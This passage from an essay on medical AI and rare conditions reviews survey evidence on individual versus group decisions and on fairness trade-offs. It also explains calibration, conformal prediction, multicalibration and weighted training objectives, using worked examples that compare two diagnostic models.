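The facts also have to be ones that a hospital could reasonably record, such as a diagnosis, a genotype or an unusual anatomy. If every detail about a patient counted, a fixed model's answer would be either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Almost any new system would then lower somebody's prospects, because it will eventually make a mistake that a doctor would have avoided.

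## How do doctors, patients and the public weigh one patient against many?

In 1990 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people judge a medical problem differently when they consider one patient rather than many. They gave physicians and students short scenarios with the same medical facts, describing either a single patient or a group of similar patients. Physicians who considered one patient were, for example, more willing to order an extra test. In a scenario about a blood condition, students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment for one woman than for many women like her, although the treatment was beneficial on average.

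A doctor sees one patient at a time, while a hospital choosing between models A and B considers 10,000 patients. If Redelmeier and Tversky were right, the doctor and the hospital might disagree even when they accept the same facts.

Such a disagreement could be rational. Suppose a treatment gives half of patients ten more years of life and shortens the lives of the other half by two years. An official responsible for ten patients can expect a total gain of about 40 years. A single patient will either gain ten years or lose two, not gain the average of four, so she may refuse if she is cautious. David Asch argued in 1990 that gains and losses to different patients do not really offset each other. He and John Hershey later used this idea to explain why doctors depart from guidelines. However, the idea does not fit the blood-condition result well, because it suggests that people would be more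 cautious when deciding for one patient, and the students were less cautious.

The 1990 finding also failed to replicate. DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, gave the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied whether the jurors considered one patient or a group, whether the risks appeared as probabilities or frequencies, and how they worded the possible answers. None of these changes significantly affected how strongly the jurors recommended treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, jurors who saw the revised wording favoured treatment more often for the group than for the individual, the reverse of the 1990 finding.

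In a later experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, 69 young doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine from best (1) to worst (10). Each vaccine prevented some flu but occasionally caused a reaction twice as bad as flu. Participants treating one patient ranked "no vaccine" about 8.4 on average, and those treating 1,000 ranked it about 8.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet 73% of the undergraduates predicted that "no vaccine" would look better or worse if the number of patients changed.

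The researchers suspected that people decide what is best for one patient and then repeat that decision for everyone, without weighing one patient's gain against another's loss. In 1992 Redelmeier and Tversky had found that people accepted a risky treatment for knee pain more readily when one patient would have it repeatedly, and so would receive all the gains and losses. The participants in the vaccine experiment may therefore have been respecting the separateness of persons. But someone who added up each vaccine's value over 1,000 similar patients would also rank the vaccines the same way as for one patient, so the experiment cannot distinguish a utilitarian from a critic of aggregation.

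### The rule of rescue

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the urge to save an identified person at almost any cost. He asked whether this urge should limit assessments that compare the costs and benefits of medical technologies. The outcry over Oregon's ranking of treatments is a standard example of the urge.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, offer a partial explanation. Participants first identified pairs of treatments they considered equally good overall, one better for health and the other cheaper. When they then had to choose, members of the public picked the one that was better for health 92% of the time, and experts 84%. Having to choose apparently led people to give health more weight than cost, which may be why they overlook what the money could do for someone else.

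The young woman whose lungs failed after she took Bactrim was the kind of patient who prompts a rescue, and her doctors considered a lung transplant. Nobody can picture the patients the same warning system will miss next year. A hospital guided by the rule of rescue might spend heavily on treating her after the system missed her, but little on improving it for the next patient. Frick and his critics disagree about whether an identified victim has a stronger claim than an unidentified one.

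### Does the public favour rare diseases?

If people valued rarity in itself, they would favour a patient with a rare disease over an equally ill patient with a common one. *Prioritizing Rare Diseases* (Wiss, Levin and colleagues, 2017) reports a postal survey that put this choice to randomly selected Swedes, of whom 1,270 replied. When treatment cost the same for both diseases, 42.7% had no preference, 33.3% favoured the patient with the common disease and 23.9% favoured the patient with the rare one. Support for treating the common disease grew when the rare one was more expensive to treat.

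The answers also depended on presentation. More people chose the rare disease when the survey gave the proportion of patients in need who would be treated instead of their number. Treating 50 patients out of 100 sounds more impressive than treating 50 out of 10,000, though it helps just as many people. Identifying the patient with the rare disease made respondents more willing to favour patients with the common disease, contrary to the rule of rescue. This result may be fragile, since an earlier report on the survey, *Preferences for Prioritizing Patients with Rare Diseases*, found that identification had no major effect. The earlier report also found that people were more often indifferent when the question concerned individuals instead of groups.

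People express more support for treating rare diseases when they don't have to choose between patients. *Healthcare resource allocation for rare diseases*, a Swiss paper, reports that many survey respondents supported treating rare diseases even at a higher price, but support fell when they had to choose between a common disease and a rare one that cost four times as much to treat. *Engaging the Canadian public on reimbursement decision-making for drugs for rare diseases* reports a survey of 1,631 people. One of the most popular proposals was to fund drugs for rare diseases only if they were cost-effective, but half of the respondents agreed with funding them regardless of how well they worked.

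Other researchers have found more support. Richardson (2015), in *Evidence of a public preference for funding high cost ultra rare disorders*, reports that Australians favoured funding some of these treatments. In several experiments elsewhere, people chose drugs for rare diseases despite the higher cost. But they may have been responding to things that often accompany rarity, such as severe illness, rather than to rarity itself.

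In *What Drives Public Preference for Rare Drugs Coverage in China?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 576 people to rate 11 possible reasons for funding a drug. Rarity was not among the six reasons the researchers kept for their main experiment, which involved 622 other people. The size of the health gain mattered most to these participants. On average, they were less willing to fund drugs for patients whose quality of life without treatment was very poor, which is the opposite of what the priority view recommends, but about a quarter strongly favoured severely ill patients.

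Vargas, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, asked 1,099 Australians to choose between pairs of drugs for rare diseases. Participants preferred drugs that prolonged life and had strong evidence behind them, but seemed indifferent to whether patients had any other treatment. The preference for strong evidence disadvantages people with the rarest diseases, because researchers struggle to find enough of them for a trial.

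### The fear of being overlooked

In most of these surveys, people decided for others. Patients thinking about their own care have a different worry, that a machine will take less account than a human of what is distinctive about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their studies, people were less likely to use care from an AI than from a human and were willing to pay less for it. Those who considered themselves more unique resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor's decision, or when the care was for somebody else.

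If people objected to AI on the principle that every patient deserves individual attention, we would expect them to object on behalf of strangers too. Feeling unique also differs from having a rare condition. Most people who fear that a machine will overlook them have common conditions, which current systems handle best, while a patient with an undiagnosed rare disease may assume her case is ordinary.

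The resistance is also weaker than it first seems. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the studies, in which people compared a human with a second provider on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores meant a preference for the second provider. Average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.25 when the second provider was an AI with a slightly better record than the human, and from 5.48 to 5.97 when the AI's record was much better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had claimed only that people prefer a human when all else is equal. In one of their experiments, whether the provider was human mattered slightly more to people than accuracy, but accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%.

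Later findings are mixed. In two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* found that about one person in ten would choose an AI physician over a human one. Feeling that human doctors neglected one's uniqueness explained who chose the AI, but fear of neglect by the AI did not. In an American experiment, *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, 52.9% chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the clinic rose by 48% when people heard that the AI was more accurate than specialists, and by 27% when the clinic promised to listen carefully to the patient.

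The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a larger survey, in which 3,000 American adults each evaluated 12 imaginary medical visits, choosing between two at a time. High accuracy had the largest effect, raising the likelihood of choosing a visit by up to 32.5%, while the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4%. People also preferred AI trained on representative data. The researchers did not ask whether people would accept lower overall accuracy to protect patients whom the data represent poorly.

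The systematic review *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care* found that some health professionals have similar concerns and doubt whether AI can handle unexpected or unique cases. *Lost in digitalization* argues that medical AI can disregard a patient's psychology and preferences, and that this may harm her even without discriminating against any group. The results for patients with ultra-rare diseases also give these concerns some basis, although those patients are not necessarily the ones who are worried.

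### Trading accuracy for a minority

The studies closest to the choice between models A and B concern social groups rather than rare diseases. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 American adults to choose between two algorithms in lending, insurance and health care. One was more accurate overall but made more errors about women, people of colour or people with disabilities. The other reduced this gap in errors but was less accurate overall. Each person made 12 choices, in which the size of the gap and the loss of accuracy varied at random.

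| Size | Chose the more equal algorithm when it lost this much accuracy | Chose it when the other algorithm disadvantaged the group by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 47% |
| 10% | 56% | 53% |
| 20% | 39% | 61% |

In health care, participants chose the more equal algorithm 51.9% of the time, slightly less often than in lending or insurance. After adjusting for other features of the choice, the researchers estimated that Democrats would choose the more equal algorithm 66% of the time and Republicans 33%.

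Model B is only half a percentage point less accurate overall than Model A, and A's error rate is 75 percentage points higher for rare cases than for common ones. If people thought about rare conditions as they think about sex or race, most would probably choose B. They may not, since respondents in the Swedish survey leaned slightly towards the common disease. People may want to protect women and ethnic minorities because of past discrimination, a reason that doesn't apply in the same way to rare diseases.

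The cause of an accuracy gap between groups also seems to affect how fair people think it is. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the fairness of imaginary systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on the first group was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems, which were 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. When the separate models differed like this, people tended to rate the unequal system as the fairest, even though the system that was 88% accurate for both would have helped one group without harming the other.

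This preference was clearest when the group with worse results had more training data, which suggested that its cancers were harder to detect. When the group with better results also had more data, the ratings did not differ significantly. People may excuse a gap more readily when it comes from a difficult diagnosis than when it comes from a shortage of training cases. Rare diseases can involve both causes. The study included only 85 people, most of them with some technical training, and people who judge a system fair may not want it adopted.

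Other surveys differ on how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. *From Awareness to Action* (2026) found that 84% of the public-health researchers it surveyed would accept some loss of accuracy, 6% would accept a significant loss and 10% would accept none. Yet 81% reported little or no monitoring of fairness in their own work. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants considering prison, mortgage and insurance decisions tended to prefer a system with high bias and no inaccuracy over the alternatives.

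### A neglected value or an effect of wording?

These findings could reveal a value that utilitarian theories leave out. In the study by Mourali and colleagues, support for the more equal algorithm rose as the disadvantage to the group grew and fell as the loss of accuracy grew, as one would expect if people cared about both. The researchers worried that percentages had confused people, so they ran a second experiment, on lending, that gave 594 participants the number of errors per 100 applicants instead, and they found the same pattern. Support for the more equal algorithm fell from 83% when it was two points less accurate to 15% when it was 15 points less accurate.

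The public might also overlook a good reason to favour rare diseases. *Size Does Matter! Prioritizing Rare Diseases for Luck Egalitarian Reasons* (Andersen, Albertsen and colleagues, 2026) argues that egalitarian principles might justify giving them special priority. Luck egalitarians think it unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck. A patient with a rare disease is unlucky to be ill, and unlucky again that few others share her illness, so doctors know less about it.

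The opposing view is that many of these preferences come from how researchers word the question. A larger study did not find the difference that Redelmeier and Tversky reported, and support for rare diseases changed when the Swedish survey described the same patients as a proportion. A hospital could say that model B raises sensitivity for the rare condition from 20% to 70%, or that B gets 50 more patients right and 99 more wrong. Both statements are true, but the first would probably win B more support. If people changed their minds on hearing the second, their original answer would be weak evidence of what they value.

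This argument is strong against a preference for helping patients with rare conditions just because they are rare, but the surveys give little reason to think people have that preference. It is weaker against concern about unequal error rates, because that concern persisted when Mourali and colleagues presented the errors more concretely. A framing effect also doesn't show which description is misleading. People who hear only the totals may not realise that A gives the 100 rare-case patients a much lower chance of a correct diagnosis. Researchers could test this by giving people both descriptions, letting them discuss the choice and checking whether their answers stop changing.

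Even a settled majority view might partly reflect who stands to gain. In the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues, women and Black participants were more likely than men and White participants to choose the more equal algorithm. If a condition is as common as the one model A tends to miss, only about ten people in a random survey of 1,000 would have it, so the result would mostly reflect the views of people who do better with A.

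## Can a prediction be accurate for one particular patient?

People who fear that a machine will overlook what makes them different want a system that is right for them, not just right on average. Azhir and colleagues want the same for patients with rare conditions. This demand is easy to understand when the system gives a yes-or-no diagnosis, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. But medical AI often gives a probability instead, and it is much harder to explain what would make "a 10% chance" the right number for one person.

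### One patient, several risks

Ruth, an imaginary 45-year-old, smokes and has lupus, an autoimmune disease. She comes to hospital with chest pain, and her doctor looks up what share of earlier patients with chest pain were having a heart attack.

| Group that Ruth belongs to | Patients on record | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Smokers | 2,500 | 12% |
| People with lupus | 150 | 8% |
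| Women under 50 who smoke and have lupus | 3 | 0% |

Every figure correctly describes a group that includes Ruth, but the figures all differ. This is the reference class problem. The smallest group resembles her most, but it is almost useless because it has only three women. Even if a third of such women had heart attacks, there would be a 30% chance of seeing none in a group that size. The doctor could combine the figures in a statistical model, but the answer would depend on the model and on which features she included. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that "truly individual risks do not exist", because each person belongs to an infinite number of groups.

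More detail about the patient may not solve the problem. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid discusses the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. As we match Sam with other people on more and more features, the death rate among them might settle at a stable value, which Dawid calls "deep" risk. He sees little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Complete information might also replace the probability with certainty, just as the positions of all the particles might determine how a coin will land.

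### What "this patient's probability" could mean

Some theories treat probability as a property of groups. On the frequency view, Ruth's risk is the share of heart attacks among people like her, and it applies to her only if those people match her in every relevant respect. Other theories apply probability to the single case. On the personal view, Ruth's risk expresses the odds at which her doctor would bet on a heart attack, given everything the doctor knows. The doctor can use a group's frequency only while she knows nothing that distinguishes Ruth from the rest of the group. On the propensity view, Ruth has a real tendency to have a heart attack, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill. Dawid objects that this view gives little guidance on how to measure the tendency, except by going back to frequencies.

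Even a single theory can give two different risks for the same person. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a new antibiotic could look at the patient's reactions to other antibiotics or at other patients' reactions to this one. She should use both, but it is far from obvious how to combine them.

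Dawid then tries the opposite approach. He lets a forecaster assign each person a probability by any method and compares the forecasts with what happens. The forecaster is calibrated if, among the people given a probability of $p$, a share $p$ turn out to have the condition:

$$P\big(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p\big) = p$$

Here $X$ is what the record holds about a patient, $f(X)$ is the forecast, and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has the condition.

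A calibrated model can still give every patient a misleading risk. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk and 100 of them have the disease, so its predictions are calibrated. If 55 of the sick patients come from a group of 100 with an unusual gene, the rate is 55% in that group and 5% among the other 900, so 10% is wrong for both groups.

Dawid therefore makes the test stricter. The forecasts must also match the frequencies in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. For a weather forecaster, one such subset is the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Any two forecasters who pass this test with the same information must come to agree in the long run. This agreement is the closest Dawid comes to a correct individual risk, and it still depends on the information used. A forecaster could also change the numbers for any finite set of people and still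 pass, so the test does not determine the right number for Ruth.

### Equally good models that disagree

Two models can each be right about 90% of patients and still disagree about as many as 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different patients. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A patient's diagnosis may then depend on which model her hospital uses.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much the estimated cancer risk of a patient with an ovarian tumour varies between models. They estimated the risk of each of 100 real patients with 59,400 models trained on partly synthetic data. When they changed only the random sample of training patients, more data removed most of the variation. The range that held the middle 95% of a patient's estimates averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000.

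They then also varied the type of model, the definitions of some measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients, the range averaged 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. Yet average performance across all patients hardly changed. If doctors had recommended surgery whenever the estimated risk reached 10%, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different recommendation from the majority for a given patient.

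Some of this spread is avoidable, since a hospital in Leuven need not use a model trained on patients in Rome. But doctors usually see only one model's estimate and can't know what the others would have given. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a hospital may still use a model that improves results overall. Better overall results do seem a good reason to adopt a model, but they are a weaker reason for a particular woman to have surgery because her estimate was 11%, when an equally good model might have given 6%.

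### A guarantee that covers 90% of patients

A system can express its uncertainty by giving a range of values, or a list of possible diagnoses, instead of one answer. Conformal prediction sets such ranges so that they contain the true value for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Developers measure the model's error on, say, 99 patients whom they did not use in training, and rank the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error becomes the margin around every new prediction. If the next patient comes from the same population, the model's error for her is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin.

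This works for any model, though a poor model will need wide margins. If $C(X)$ is the range or list given to a patient with record $X$, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 0.9$$

Statisticians call it marginal, because it averages over all patients. A patient would rather have the conditional guarantee, which holds for every possible record $x$:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 0.9$$

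The gap between them can be as wide as possible for a small group. In the hospital with 100 rare-case patients among its 10,000, suppose the system's ranges are wrong for all 100. It can still reach 90% overall by covering 9,000 of the other 9,900 patients:

$$0.99 \times 90.9\% + 0.01 \times 0\% = 90\%$$

Raising the overall guarantee to 99% would not rule this out, because those 100 patients could be the only ones it fails. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that a 90% overall guarantee implies that at least 80% of patients have at least a 50% chance of a correct range. The same bound guarantees nothing for the worst-served 10% of patients.

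Researchers have found milder versions of this in medical data. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on images of seven skin conditions. It met its overall target by covering ordinary moles more often than the target rate and the other six conditions, including melanoma, less often. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, examined forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. In 57 of 68 checks, a standard method covered a high-risk group less often than its target rate. For example, ranges set to be right 90% of the time across the whole population were right for about 83% of visits by patients with severe symptoms.

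### Why nobody can guarantee it for every patient

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no method can usefully give the conditional guarantee without assumptions about the data. For a quantity like blood pressure, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide. For a diagnosis, Vovk shows that each candidate disease would have to appear on the list at least 90% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the average list would hold at least 900.

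This is because a sufficiently detailed record has never occurred before. No matter how many patients the developers have studied, they can't rule out that people with exactly this record differ from everyone with a similar one, and a guarantee without assumptions has to allow for that. The result doesn't apply when several patients have identical records, but then the guarantee again covers a group.

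Guaranteeing coverage only for larger groups barely helps if the list includes every group that anyone could define. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a crude method. To cover 90% of every group that makes up at least 1% of patients, a developer can raise the overall guarantee to 99.9%. The system then misses about 10 patients in 10,000, so even if all 10 belong to the same group of 100, it covers 90% of that group. The predicted ranges will usually be far too wide to be useful, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

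Doctors assume that patients with similar records will have similar outcomes. Lei and Wasserman show that under conditions of this kind, a method can approach the conditional guarantee as the data grow. The assumption is often reasonable, but it is least safe for some patients whose cases are rare, since a single altered letter in a gene can lead to different outcomes for two people whose records otherwise match.

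### Many overlapping groups

Developers can do more if they name the groups in advance. The simplest approach is to set a separate margin for each group, but each group must have enough patients. With only four, a new patient's error is equally likely to rank in any of five places, so even a margin as wide as the largest of the four errors gives only 80% coverage. A 95% range needs at least 19 patients. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, a hospital would have to study about 190,000 people to expect 19 cases.

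Zhong and colleagues saw this failure in people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. When 95% ranges were calculated separately for this group, they contained the true value at only 58% of visits. When the researchers pooled more data and never let a group's range be narrower than the one for the whole population, coverage rose to 93%, but the ranges were about 60% wider than a pooled population-wide range. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that methods that adapt to each patient using similar patients often gave much larger and less stable lists of possible answers.

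Multicalibration applies the idea of named groups to probabilities. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group $G$ on a long list, and the groups may overlap:

$$P\big(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p,\; X \in G\big) \approx p \quad \text{for every } G \text{ and } p$$

A developer can build such a model by searching for a group whose forecasts are too high or too low, correcting those forecasts, and repeating until no large error remains. In the earlier example, the program would find the 100 patients with the unusual gene, raise their forecast from 10% to 55%, and lower everyone else's to 5%.

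This would help Ruth, whose doctor would no longer have to choose whether to compare her with women under 50, smokers or people with lupus. The number the model gave her would be about right, on average, for the members of each group who received the same number. It might still be wrong for women who belong to all three groups, because three such patients in the past data are too few to check. Two multicalibrated models could also give her different numbers. The method can help only groups that somebody has recorded. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers have mostly applied such methods to groups like race and sex, which usually have plenty of patients in the data. Patients with rare cases often have few others like them in the data.

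### Does precision medicine escape the average?

Precision medicine, also called personalised medicine, aims to fit care to each patient's biology and circumstances. Azhir and colleagues see a "precision–population paradox" in using AI for this purpose. Precision medicine looks for the treatment $T$ with the best expected outcome for a patient with features $x$, while developers look for the parameters $\theta$ with the best expected result over the whole population:

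$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid x] \qquad\qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(f_\theta(x))\big]$$

$U$ stands for how good the result is. The two aims conflict less than the word "paradox" suggests, because both formulas contain an average. The first formula averages over everyone who shares the patient's recorded features, and the second averages those group averages. The aims therefore conflict only when a model is too simple or has too few cases to learn from.

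The economist Charles Manski makes the averaging explicit in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (2018). If doctors know how outcomes vary with the features they can observe, the best policy is to group patients who share those features and give each group the care with the highest mean benefit. Observing another feature can raise the mean benefit, because doctors can then treat the new subgroups differently.

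Suppose 100 patients have the same record. A drug would add 10 units of well-being for each of 30 patients and take away 5 from each of the other 70. Treating everyone would do a net harm of 50 units, so the doctors treat nobody. A new test then splits the patients in half.

| Test result | Would benefit | Would be harmed | Net effect of treating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 25 | 25 | +125 |
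| Negative | 5 | 45 | −175 |

The doctors now treat only the half of patients who test positive, and gain 125 units. The care is more personal than before, but it harms 25 patients and leaves out five whom the drug would have helped. Another test might identify some of these patients, but treatment based on its groups would also harm some patients and leave out others who would have benefited.

Real tools leave out features that could matter. Manski describes a widely used American calculator for breast cancer risk that uses eight features. It groups all white women together, although Ashkenazi Jewish women are thought to be more likely to carry a harmful BRCA mutation. It also includes the number of a woman's close relatives who have had breast cancer, but not how many close relatives she has. One guideline recommends some form of more aggressive care when the five-year risk exceeds 1.7%,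 so a missing feature could change the advice a woman gets.

A doctor could take such details into account, but her predictions might not be more accurate. Manski reviews decades of psychological research in which statistical formulas predicted more accurately than clinicians, even when the clinicians had extra information. He adds that most of these studies tested yes-or-no predictions, and that they did not test how well doctors understand what their patients want.

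### The N-of-1 proposal

*An N-of-1 Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem for Precision Medicine* proposes replacing a single model with many specialised ones, each covering a field such as cardiology or geriatrics. A coordinating program would estimate how reliable each model is for the particular patient and combine their answers. It would also show the doctor where the answers differ and whether the patient looks unlike most patients in the data.

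The researchers tested a simple version on 12,400 simulated patients, 400 of whom belonged to a rare group. It raised accuracy in that group from 46% to 88%, and overall accuracy from 79.9% to 81.3%. But the comparison was uneven, because the rare group's outcomes depended entirely on one measurement, which the specialised model received and the ordinary model did not. Without that measurement, no model could have done better than chance for these patients. When the researchers removed the specialised model, accuracy for the most unusual 12% of patients fell from 90.6% to 82.2%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 81.9%.

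The test therefore shows the value of a decisive measurement and of sending patients to a model that can use it. But the specialised model was trained on about 240 members of the rare group, so the test does not show that the system predicts without relying on group averages. A fairer test would give the ordinary model the same measurement.

The name comes from N-of-1 trials, which do study one person. A patient alternates between treatments, and her doctor compares how she does on each. This is about as individual as medical evidence gets, though it still averages over periods in that patient's life. These trials suit stable, chronic conditions, so one could not have helped the young woman whose lungs failed after a single course of Bactrim.

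### What a patient can reasonably ask for

Ruth can ask her doctors to use all the relevant evidence they can reasonably get, so she would have a real grievance if a system ignored her lupus when it could have used it. She cannot demand certainty, and if no probability belongs to her alone, she cannot complain that the hospital failed to find it. Using evidence well also means giving it no more weight than it deserves. Dawid points out that forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to check, and that it can be sensible to rely on fewer features whose meaning is well tested.

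Ruth can also ask to be told what remains unknown. Manski thinks a doctor should sometimes answer with a range, such as 20% to 40%, when the evidence supports nothing more exact. An honest answer to Ruth would mention that only three earlier patients closely resembled her. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a patient's decision can be individual even though the risk estimate is not. Two women with the same estimated risk of ovarian cancer may reasonably make different decisions about surgery, because one dreads the operation and the other dreads waiting.

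## What does it cost to train for the patients served worst, and who pays?

Telling a patient how little doctors know about cases like hers is honest, but it does not improve the prediction. To improve predictions for patients with rare cases, developers can change the goal they use to train or choose a model. Each goal reflects a view of fairness, and some favor model A while others favor model B.

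| Goal | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 94.25% | 93.76% | A |
| Highest accuracy in the worst-served group | 20% | 70% | B |
| Highest accuracy on rare cases, with at least 95% on common cases | 20% | Ruled out | A |
| Highest accuracy on rare cases, with at least 94% on common cases | 20% | 70% | B |
| Smallest gap between common and rare cases | 75 points | 24 points | B |

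Worst-group training, or choosing the model whose worst-served group does best, resembles Rawls's idea of choosing the society whose worst-off person fares best. The comparison is imperfect because the group with the lowest accuracy may have only a harmless rash. Worst-group training also ignores how many patients are in each group, so it would favour model B even if the rare condition affected one patient in a million. A floor guarantees a minimum accuracy for patients with common conditions, but here moving it by one percentage point can change which model the hospital gets.

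The number of people in each group who get a disease can matter even when the groups are men and women. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) discusses a survey about three imaginary skin-cancer models whose accuracy differed by sex. If the models detected breast cancer instead, which men get far less often, an extra percentage point of accuracy for women could strengthen the case for the model that serves them better, if that model missed fewer cancers overall.

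### Four ways to change the goal

The simplest change is to multiply each patient's penalty by a weight $w_i$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Average-loss training sets every weight to 1. If a developer gives each rare-case patient a weight of 2, A's errors count as 495 + 160 = 655 and B's as 594 + 60 = 654, so B wins by one. Oversampling, which means showing the model the rare cases more often, should have much the same effect. Azhir and colleagues want the weights to depend on more than rarity:

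$$w_i = b + \alpha m_i + \beta d_i + \gamma e_i$$

Every patient starts with the same weight $b$. The other terms add weight for her risk of death ($m_i$), for the medical knowledge her case could provide ($d_i$) and for belonging to a group that health care underserves ($e_i$).

Azhir and colleagues criticise an older method, cost-sensitive learning, partly because it needs a table of how bad each kind of error is, and such tables are often missing or disputed. But setting $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ requires much the same information.

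Focal loss gives more weight to patients whom the model finds difficult, so nobody has to specify which patients are rare. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, the penalty is

$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

$\gamma$ controls how strongly the formula discounts easy cases, and $\alpha$ is an optional weight for each type of answer. Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 90% for each of 99 common-case patients, but only 10% for one rare-case patient. With $\gamma$ at 0 and $\alpha$ at 1, the formula is an ordinary logarithmic penalty, and the rare-case patient accounts for about 18% of the total loss. With $\gamma$ at 2, she accounts for about 95%. But if she were one patient in 10,000, her share would be only about 15% even with $\gamma$ at 2. This fits Azhir and colleagues' warning that focal loss does not solve the problem when prevalence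 is far below 1%. Focal loss also gives the same boost to a common-case patient with a blurred scan or a wrong label.

Worst-group training minimises the highest mean loss in any group $g$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program that approaches this goal gradually. It starts with equal weights for all groups. After each batch of cases, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. With two groups, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 1, the weights move from 50% each to 27% and 73%.

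Azhir and colleagues worry that worst-group training could sacrifice too much accuracy on common conditions. They prefer a weighted sum with a floor:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{common}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{rare}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{common}} \ge P_{\text{baseline}}$$

With error rates as the losses, A scores $0.05 + 0.80\lambda$ and B scores $0.06 + 0.30\lambda$. B is therefore the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.02, as long as the floor allows it.

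### Measuring neglect

Azhir and colleagues also propose ways to check whether a finished model neglects rare cases. The rare-case performance gap, which is performance on common cases minus performance on rare ones, is 75 points for A and 24 for B. The rare-case calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from its actual success rate among rare-case patients. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers for 60 of these patients and 60% confident for the other 40, but is right for only half of each group. Its confidence is off by 40 points for the first group and 10 for the second, an average of 28 points per patient. A doctor who relied on that confidence might stop looking for another explanation too soon.

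To decide which conditions need this monitoring, the researchers divide a score for clinical importance by the condition's prevalence, and suggest monitoring any condition whose result exceeds a threshold such as 100. They do not give the importance score a scale, so the threshold has no definite meaning yet. For a condition that affects one person in a million, an importance score of just 0.001 would give a result of 1,000, so even a harmless rash could qualify if it were rare enough.

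### Who should choose the weights?

Azhir and colleagues call the choice of $\lambda$ "profoundly political". They ask who decides that giant cell myocarditis, a rare inflammation that can make the heart fail suddenly, deserves a $\lambda$ of 10 while another rare condition gets 2. At a prevalence of 1%, a $\lambda$ of 10 makes each patient with the condition count as much as 990 patients without it, so the floor would provide almost all the protection for common-case patients.

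The researchers would leave the choice to committees of clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists, like those that write clinical guidelines. The committees would record their reasons and revisit the numbers as evidence changes. Hospitals could reach different answers. For example, a referral centre for rare heart disease might choose a higher $\lambda$ than a community hospital.

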